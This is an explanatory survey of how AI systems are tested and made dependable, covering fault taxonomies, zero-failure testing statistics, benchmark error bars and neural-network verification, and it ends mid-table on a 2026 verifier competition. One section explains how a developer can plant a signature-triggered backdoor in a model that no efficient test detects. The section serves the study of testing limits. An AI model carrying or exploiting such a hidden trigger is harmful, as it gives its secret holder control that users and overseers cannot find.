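# Testing and Mitigation for Trustworthy AI: What Is Done About Unpredictability and Faults, and How Well It Works

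## What can go wrong in an AI system, and what each measure is meant to do

Engineering standards define trustworthiness as a system's ability to meet people's expectations in a way that somebody can check. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder both to meet those expectations and to check that they have been met. Most AI systems acquire their behaviour through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so developers and users can't always predict what a system will do with a new input. AI systems also run on ordinary software and chips, which have their own defects. Engineers have proposed many measures against these failures, including statistical testing, mathematical proof, duplicated components, monitors that check a system while it runs, and surveillance after release. How well a measure achieves its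 purpose is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of evidence people have collected.

### Trustworthiness, verification, validation and evaluation

The definition comes from *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report by ISO/IEC, a joint committee of two international standards bodies. Depending on the product, the characteristics that matter may include reliability, safety, security, privacy and transparency. ISO/IEC defines trust separately, as a person's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. Trust and trustworthiness don't always match, since people sometimes trust bad systems and distrust good ones.

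The definition does not specify whose expectations count. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. They also note that scholars use the word both for a property of the system and for a user's perception of it, which a questionnaire can measure. Measures against faults and unpredictability act on the property, so that is the sense that matters for judging them.

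A supermarket scale shows how evaluation, verification and validation differ. Suppose a shop orders a self-service scale with a camera that recognises fruit, and the contract requires it to name forty kinds of fruit and vegetable, get at least 95% right on a set of 2,000 photographs, and answer within a second. An engineer who runs the photographs through the scale and finds it right on 96% has carried out an evaluation, which is a measurement of behaviour on a chosen task and needs no pass mark. Comparing the 96% and the response time with the contract is verification, which in ISO/IEC's shorthand confirms that "the system was built right". Validation confirms that "the right system was built", which here means finding out whether the scale does its job in the shop, where lemons arrive in fogged plastic bags and organic apples look exactly like cheaper ones. The scale can pass verification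 and fail validation because the contract doesn't require it to recognise fruit in bags.

*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term. Verification and validation are evaluations with a particular goal. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure; interviewing users is another method. NIST calls these collectively TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Validation, unlike verification, requires the evaluator to know the system's use, setting and users. In AI, the people who understand the model often lack this knowledge. NIST observes that a developer may understand a model deeply but have little idea how resellers and customers use it, while an end user may know how it is used but understand little about the model.

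### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary computer engineers use for things going wrong. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service.

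Suppose a programmer at the scale's manufacturer assigns lemons the price code for limes. This fault can lie dormant for months, until someone weighs a lemon and activates it. The scale then has the wrong code in its memory, which is an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system doesn't use the wrong value, overwrites it, or corrects it using spare information. If the scale prints the wrong price, it has failed. One component's failure is a fault for anything that depends on it. Here, the stock system records a sale of limes and orders more.

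A system can also do exactly what its specification requires and still fail, as with the bagged lemons. Avižienis and colleagues attribute such failures to faults in the specification. They acknowledge that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure. They use "validation" only for checking the specification, which is narrower than ISO/IEC's usage.

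The chain fits less well when behaviour comes from training. If the camera mistakes a bagged lemon for a lime, all the code may be correct, and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are what the training procedure was supposed to produce. The missing photographs of bags can still be called a fault, because a fault need only be a presumed cause. But this fault is usually identified only after the failure, and identifying it does not show which weights to change.

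Avižienis and colleagues sort the responses to faults into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system through design rules, safer programming languages and better development processes. Fault removal finds and corrects them, before release or during use. Fault tolerance stops the remaining faults from causing failures. The system detects an error and then returns to a saved state, moves to a new error-free state, or uses redundant information to mask the error. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults there are, how often they will occur and what their consequences will be.

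Developers cannot rely on just one of fault prevention, removal, forecasting and tolerance. Prevention is imperfect, so they need removal. Removal misses some faults and occasionally introduces new ones, so they also need forecasting. Where people depend heavily on a system, developers need tolerance too, and they must test the hardware and software that provide it.

Fault tolerance also depends on an assumption about which faults will occur. Running two identical processors protects against the loss of one because hardware components mostly fail independently. It doesn't protect against a design mistake that both contain, for which engineers need separately designed versions. Similarly, two copies of one neural network make the same mistake on the same input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments on agents, which are AI systems that carry out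 multi-step tasks by calling tools and acting on their surroundings. Agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

### Where unpredictability comes from

The ISO/IEC report, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), ties predictability to "the human capacity to infer the next actions of an AI system". On this account, a perfectly repeatable system can still be unpredictable. A network with no random element may give the same answer to the same photograph every time, while nobody can predict its answer to the next one. Nondeterminism, meaning different outputs from the same model on the same input, is therefore only part of the problem. In one place, however,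 the report equates a reliable AI system with one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. By that standard, a system that always gives the same wrong answer is reliable. Avižienis and colleagues avoid this flaw by defining reliability as continuity of correct service.

Learning from data is probably the deepest source of unpredictability. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, contrasts AI with traditional systems, whose builders earn trust through formal verification, testing, fault tolerance and known operating limits. AI systems learn from data, and no design fully defines them. The scale's developers never write down how to recognize a lemon. They supply labelled photographs and an accuracy target, which don't specify how the scale should classify any other photograph. Training determines how it does so, without anyone choosing the result.

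Inputs unlike the training data can expose a model's faults. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. In a system that recognizes melons from images, a new variety or a dirty lens is enough to cause it. The shift may seem small to a person, and the model may give no sign that anything is unusual.

Developers introduce some unpredictability on purpose, through random sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the surrounding software usually uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and one unlucky pick early in an answer can change the rest of it. Developers can turn random sampling off, but the answer can still be wrong.

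Even then, two runs may disagree, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A chip that runs a neural network adds up very long series of numbers, and the order can vary from run to run. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate words are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide between them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) fairly criticizes researchers' tendency to treat rounding effects, sensitivity to the wording of a request and inconsistency over repeated runs as separate curiosities, when all of them are problems of reliability.

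An AI system can also go wrong when it or its surroundings change. The basis for its decisions drifts when a developer updates the model or the system keeps learning in use. Pan and colleagues describe a change in the surroundings, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure from a document store. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and takes a wrong action, even though no single component appears to have failed.

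### Software defects and hardware faults

Unlike the sources above, software defects and hardware faults mean that something in the system is broken. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists software defects that can occur in any program, including bad memory handling, wrong inputs and outputs, and faulty data and control flow. AI programs often spread their work over many processor cores, which adds race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and bugs that disappear when someone tries to observe them. Fitting a trained model onto a small device, for instance by pruning parts of it, can also introduce errors.

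Hardware faults may be permanent, intermittent or transient. For example, a stray particle can cause a transient fault by briefly flipping a memory cell without damaging the chip. A fault that stops a unit is easier to deal with because people notice it. The ISO/IEC report calls faults that make a unit produce plausible but incorrect output "far more insidious". Engineers call this silent data corruption when no error signal accompanies the output.

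These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside the system. If a chatbot gives two answers to the same question, the cause may be the random draw, the order in which numbers were added, a race condition or a failing chip. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce the conditions that activate it and elusive if they cannot, and they judge that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. The cause matters most when developers try to repair the system. A programmer can correct a line of code and a technician can replace a chip, but unwanted learned behaviour can't be fixed in one place. Developers have to retrain the model or add safeguards around it, and then recheck everything that used to work.

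### The ISO/IEC catalogue of 2020

The ISO/IEC report is a convenient record of the guidance standards bodies had shortly before chatbots came into general use. Its first edition dates from May 2020, and ISO/IEC still lists it as published. The vulnerabilities it covers include unpredictability, poor specification, model updates, software defects and system hardware faults, as well as bias and deliberate attack. The mitigations include reliability and robustness measures, redundancy, functional safety, testing and checks of predictability.

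Designers can guard against hardware faults by duplicating components, adding check bits to data, or repeating a computation at another time and comparing the results. Functional safety is the discipline of making equipment respond correctly to its inputs where people could get hurt. It can take the form of a separate function that checks whether an AI system's decisions lie in a tolerable range and brings the system into a defined state when they do not. Experimenters test a robot's predictability by asking people to infer its goals and forecast its next actions. They may also time how quickly people grasp the robot's intent, or record how long people watch it, on the theory that a predictable machine needs less watching.

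According to the report, conventional software testing assumes that a system's behaviour is known and deterministic, but an AI system's behaviour is often neither. It can also be hard to decide whether a given output is right, which testers call the oracle problem. Anyone can check whether a photograph of a lemon has been labelled correctly, but judging a summary of a legal file may take a panel of experts, who may disagree. One remedy the report lists is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead of requiring a known right answer. For example, turning the photograph of the lemon upside down should not change its label.

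The report surveys these measures but does not test them. It does not compare failure rates with and without a given measure or set levels of trustworthiness, and according to its conclusion, quantifiable measurements of quality "are yet to be established". A later catalogue, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems*, covers supervision with constraints, diverse redundant components and mechanisms that switch away from a failing AI component. Inclusion in a catalogue is evidence only that experts consider a measure reasonable.

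### The measures, and what could count as evidence for them

The table lists the main measures. A system's operational profile is the range of inputs and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults to see how the system responds.

| Measure | Failure it targets | How it is supposed to work | Evidence that could show it works |
|---|---|---|---|
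| Review of specification, data and code | Faults that enter during development | Reviewers find gaps and mistakes before training or release | Experiments comparing faults left with and without review |
| Statistical testing | Wrong outputs at too high a rate for the intended use | Testers draw inputs according to the operational profile and estimate a failure rate | Sampling theory for the size of the test; field records to compare with the estimate |
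| Mathematical proof | Any breach of a stated property within a stated range of inputs | A proof rules out every breach in that range | The checked proof; field records on whether property and range were the right ones |
| Search for failing inputs | Rare failures that random sampling misses | Tools alter inputs or steer them towards failure, and developers make repairs | Experiments with known faults; evidence that repairs reduce failures in use |
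| Repeatability controls | Different outputs for the same request | Developers fix the random draw and the order of arithmetic | Repeated runs under controlled conditions |
| Redundancy and diversity | Failure of a single component | Several components do the same task, and the system compares or votes | Experiments and field records that count how often components fail together |
| Run-time monitoring and abstention | Unfamiliar inputs, unsafe outputs | A monitor blocks the output, calls a person or moves the system to a safe state | Experiments that count missed failures and false alarms; field logs |
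| Hardware checks | Wrong results from failing chips | Check bits or repeated computation reveal a mismatch | Fault injection, compared with records from machines in production |
| Predictability checks | Users' mistaken expectations | People forecast what the system will do, and designers adjust it | Controlled experiments with users |
| Change control and retesting | Failures that an update introduces | Developers record each change and repeat the affected tests | Comparisons before and after updates; incident reports |
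| Field surveillance | Failures that escaped every earlier check, and drift | Operators log failures and usage, then trigger repairs | Field records of how soon operators detect failures and whether rates fall |

Each kind of evidence in the last column supports different conclusions. Theory establishes what follows from its assumptions. For example, a proof that no change of brightness within certain limits alters the scale's answer to a given photograph holds for every such change, including those nobody tried, but it does not cover other changes, such as plastic bags. A controlled experiment can establish cause. If engineers run a system with and without a monitor and keep everything else the same, they can attribute the difference in results to the monitor. However, the faults they planted may not resemble those that occur in service, and Avižienis and colleagues consider a precise check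 of that resemblance far beyond what is generally achievable. Records of systems in use provide failure rates under real conditions if they include exposure (miles, hours or number of requests) as well as failures. They seldom isolate a cause, because software, users and surroundings all change together. An incident report establishes that a failure can happen and often how it happened. It provides no rate without a count of the uneventful cases, which is why Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes but do not calculate frequencies from them. A survey establishes what practitioners report doing or believing, but not whether a measure works.

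Evidence of any kind applies to a particular version of a system. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence stays valid only while those conditions are materially unchanged. When a developer changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow, the affected parts need testing again.

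## How much testing would be needed: the statistical limits

### A test with no failures

The most direct way to learn how often a system fails is to run it on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same mix. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is

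(1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is about 37%, so 1,000 successes are weak evidence that the system is any better than that. The chance drops to 5% at 2,995 trials, so after about 3,000 clean trials the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. By this "rule of three", the number of clean trials needed is 3 divided by the target failure rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

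Here, 95% confidence means that if a system's failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the test would show at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular system has a lower failure rate also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in all to make the same claim. If the developer then repairs the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different version. This is manageable for the supermarket scale, since an engineer can run 3,000 photographs through it in an afternoon, but it becomes a great burden when the failures that matter are very rare.

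### One failure in a billion hours

A common target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this target is not too strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one unit continuously. Ten thousand units running day and night would take 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

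Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. An observer with no prior leaning who has seen a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. So 1,000 failure-free hours justify even odds on 1,000 more, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million. In their example, an observer who gives even odds on a million hours after seeing 1,000 must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test supplied almost none of the final confidence.

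A development method's past success is unlikely to justify such a strong belief. If a method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody can measure how similar two software projects are.

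In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways around the limit. One is to extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as developers remove bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that reaching a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight would take 23 repairs, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so those that remain rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

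The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often, a year of testing would still most likely show none. Showing that the versions are independent enough therefore takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

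Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. For a system that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Somebody must still check whether each of hundreds of millions of outputs is right. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the answer key now mattered more. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Sifakis puts the requirement for autonomous systems in safety-critical roles at around one failure per 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Testing one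 unit to that level would take 34,000 years.

### Road miles and prior evidence

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. Even a car 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Some claims would require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Fleets have since covered large distances on public roads, but most of that evidence comes from cars already in use.

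In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues reply that this calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include such knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of that prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below ε". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

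When the test shows no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. The favourable part of the belief, θ, sits exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows. The rest sits just above p, the rate that the assessors want to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. To reach confidence c, the number of clean miles is then approximately

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Setting p to the human fatality rate and c to 95% gives these figures:

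| Prior confidence (θ) | Belief about the car's fatality rate (ε) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most a hundredth of the human rate | 480 million |
| 50% | At most a hundredth of the human rate | 270 million |
| 90% | At most a hundredth of the human rate | 69 million |
| 90% | At most half the human rate | 140 million |
| 90% | At most nine-tenths of the human rate | 690 million |
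| 95% | At most a hundredth of the human rate | None |

The prior shortens the test much only if the assessors are confident that the rate is well below the one they want to demonstrate. If they are 90% sure that the car is slightly better than a human driver, the required test is longer than Kalra and Paddock's. In the last row, at the other extreme, the assessors already believe what the test was supposed to establish.

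The dispute is therefore about where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, and on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would set its starting value by looking at similar systems that engineers had proved free of safety faults and counting how many turned out to be so. That is sensible, but the records are thin. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, 90% is an expert's judgement. The aviation target also remains impractical to verify this way. With 90% confidence in a rate a hundred times better than required, the 340,000 years fall only to about 86,000. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

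### The assumptions, and how AI breaks them

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, inputs match the operational profile, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure.

Three thousand photographs of the same thirty lemons are not 3,000 independent trials, and neither are a car's successive decisions about one cyclist. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. If assessors have some doubt that trials are independent, that doubt eventually undermines the confidence they gain from a failure-free test, however long it runs. A test with a few failures can support more confidence, which can eventually approach certainty. This is probably because a tester would also see an unbroken run of successes if each trial merely repeated the last, whereas scattered failures are evidence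 against such repetition.

Test inputs can completely fail to match the operational profile. Suppose the scale never misreads loose fruit but misreads 10% of bagged fruit, and 30% of purchases come in bags. It fails on 3% of purchases, but a test on only loose fruit will find no failures, no matter how many photographs it includes. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. The problem is even harder with chatbots, because nobody has a list of what people will ask, and people change their requests as they learn what the product can do.

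Frequent updates are just as much of a problem. Ten thousand copies of a system, running continuously for a week, accumulate 1.68 million hours. If none fails, the developer can claim a rate below about 1.8 failures per million hours, which is still 1,800 times the aviation target. But if the system is updated weekly, those hours were logged on a version that is already out of date. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some evidence across an update, but assessors must be able to justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. Retraining makes such a belief hard to justify, because it can change behaviour on inputs nobody meant to affect.

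The figure of 3,000 clean trials assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, 6,000 are needed. Failures can also be hard to identify: when a monitor makes a self-driving car brake and nothing happens, it takes work to decide whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on a model. They also found that when records count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even assessors who try to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

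### Error bars for benchmark scores

Language models usually get some questions wrong, so evaluators report a score, the share of questions answered correctly on a fixed set called a benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these questions as a random sample from a larger imaginary pool. If a system gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The scale that got 96% on 2,000 photographs therefore has an interval from 95.1% to 96.9%, whose lower end is just above the 95% in its contract.

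Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so each extra question about it adds less information than an unrelated question would. Miller's correction compares every pair of answers within a group and increases the standard error when they tend to be right or wrong together. If the answers in each group are always all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the test was about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. If the scale's photographs were as closely related as the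 MGSM questions, its interval would run from 94.4% to 97.6%, and the engineer could no longer be confident that it met the contract.

A language model that samples its words at random may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise, with diminishing returns. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Counting 100 questions with ten answers each as 1,000 independent questions makes the confidence interval too narrow.

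The usual formula is also inaccurate when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. By the zero-failure bound, a model that gets 20 out of 20 could still be failing on almost 14% of such questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which stay sensible in these cases. Miller's correction for grouped questions is also unreliable on small samples.

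NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The paper recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In a trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

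It also separates two kinds of variation that an average conceals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set involved reading simple tables and the other judging whether arguments were valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another. On the arguments, they were less consistent on repeated questions and varied less between questions. A user would find the errors on the arguments harder to anticipate, even though the average scores were about the same. But generalized accuracy still refers to questions like those in the benchmark, which may be quite unlike the ones users ask.

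### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The inputs considered so far come from ordinary use, but an attacker can choose them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing then faces a different kind of limit. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets somebody who knows the secret control the system's output. Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anybody can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a feasible amount of time.

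A malicious developer can add a signature check to an otherwise normal model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the developer wants; otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can do this, even one that uses each output to choose the next input.

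This result applies to any machine-learning model, but only against testers who cannot look inside it. An engineer with access to the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some learning methods that rely on randomly chosen features of the data, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the trained weights and the training data. The attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A customer who doesn't trust a supplier therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the model, however large the budget.

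The theorem shows that somebody can build a model with a hidden trigger. It does not show how often faults hide in models that nobody sabotaged, or that such faults are undetectable. It is also consistent with the zero-failure bound. A valid signature almost never turns up by chance, so 3,000 trials without a failure still bound the failure rate in ordinary use. An accidental fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 has a 95% chance of showing up in those trials. One that affects 1 in a billion will probably escape them, but only because it is rare, and a tester who looks in the right place may still find it.

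## Mathematical proof: checking the network and checking its output

A mathematical proof can rule out even one-in-a-billion faults, which random testing would probably miss. Engineers can prove that the network itself has a given property for every input in a stated range. Or they can leave the network unexamined, require a proof with each answer, and use a separate program to check the proof.

### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

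A provable statement about a network has three parts: the network with its weights fixed, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have throughout the region. For the supermarket scale, the statement might be that "lemon" gets the highest score for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel. A program called a verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks it), or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

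A tiny network is enough to show the method. Many networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the inputs are x1, between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2, between 0.1 and 0.3, and the network computes

h = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = g − h

The task is to prove that y is always above 0. Testing individual points would leave the inputs between them unchecked, so the verifier calculates with ranges, a method called interval arithmetic. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does g. This puts y between 0 (the smallest g minus the largest h) and 0.8 (the largest g minus the smallest h). Because that range includes 0, it fails to prove the property.

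In fact y never reaches 0. It would have to combine h = 0.5, which requires x1 = 0.6, with g = 0.5, which requires x1 = 0.4. Interval arithmetic loses the information that g and h depend on the same x1. One remedy is to cut each input range in half and treat the four resulting boxes separately:

| x1 | x2 | h | g | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
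| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 |

Every lower bound is at least 0.1, and the boxes cover the whole region, so the property holds. But splitting quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 input values in a very small colour photograph would produce 2^3072 boxes.

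A better remedy is to keep the formulas instead of replacing them with ranges. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so they change nothing, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. The exact range of y is therefore [0.2, 0.6].

The calculation is harder when a ReLU's input can have either sign. If x2 can go up to 0.5, for example, x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The verifier can replace the ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it, which gives h ≤ (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Subtracting this from g shows that y is at least 1/6, or about 0.17. That proves y > 0, but not a stricter property such as y ≥ 0.2. For that, the verifier considers two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 < x2, then h = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.8 because x2 > x1 ≥ 0.4. Bounding with straight lines and splitting into cases only where the bound falls short is called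 branch and bound.

### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases. With 300 of them, there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of search problems for which every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

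One member of that family, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode these conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, the only case that breaks the example condition, and 1 otherwise. More ReLUs can reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

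Reluplex, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, takes advantage of the fact that typical cases can be easier than the worst case. Without its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which the long-established simplex method handles well. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex extends simplex by letting the input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily and repairing the disagreements as it goes. It may have to split some ReLUs into two cases, but it can often avoid this. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), postponing these splits allowed Reluplex to handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

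The first serious trial of mathematical proof on neural networks was ACAS Xu, a prototype system of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes them as giving aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions. These networks suit proof unusually well because their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can specify a property for a whole class of encounters. For example, the score for the "no conflict" advice must stay within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

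Today's leading verifier is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), from a team led at the University of Illinois. It runs on graphics chips and passes straight-line bounds through all the network's layers. Many lines are valid lower bounds for an undecided ReLU, and the program tunes their slopes, called α, to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the bound still doesn't prove the property, the program splits ReLUs into cases and uses the β terms to include each case's assumptions in the calculation. It drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has an answer or runs out of time.

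### What verifiers achieved in the 2026 competition

Verifier developers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, and the table shows seven of them. Wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it.

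| Tool | Questions solved | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 41% | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 8% | 955 |

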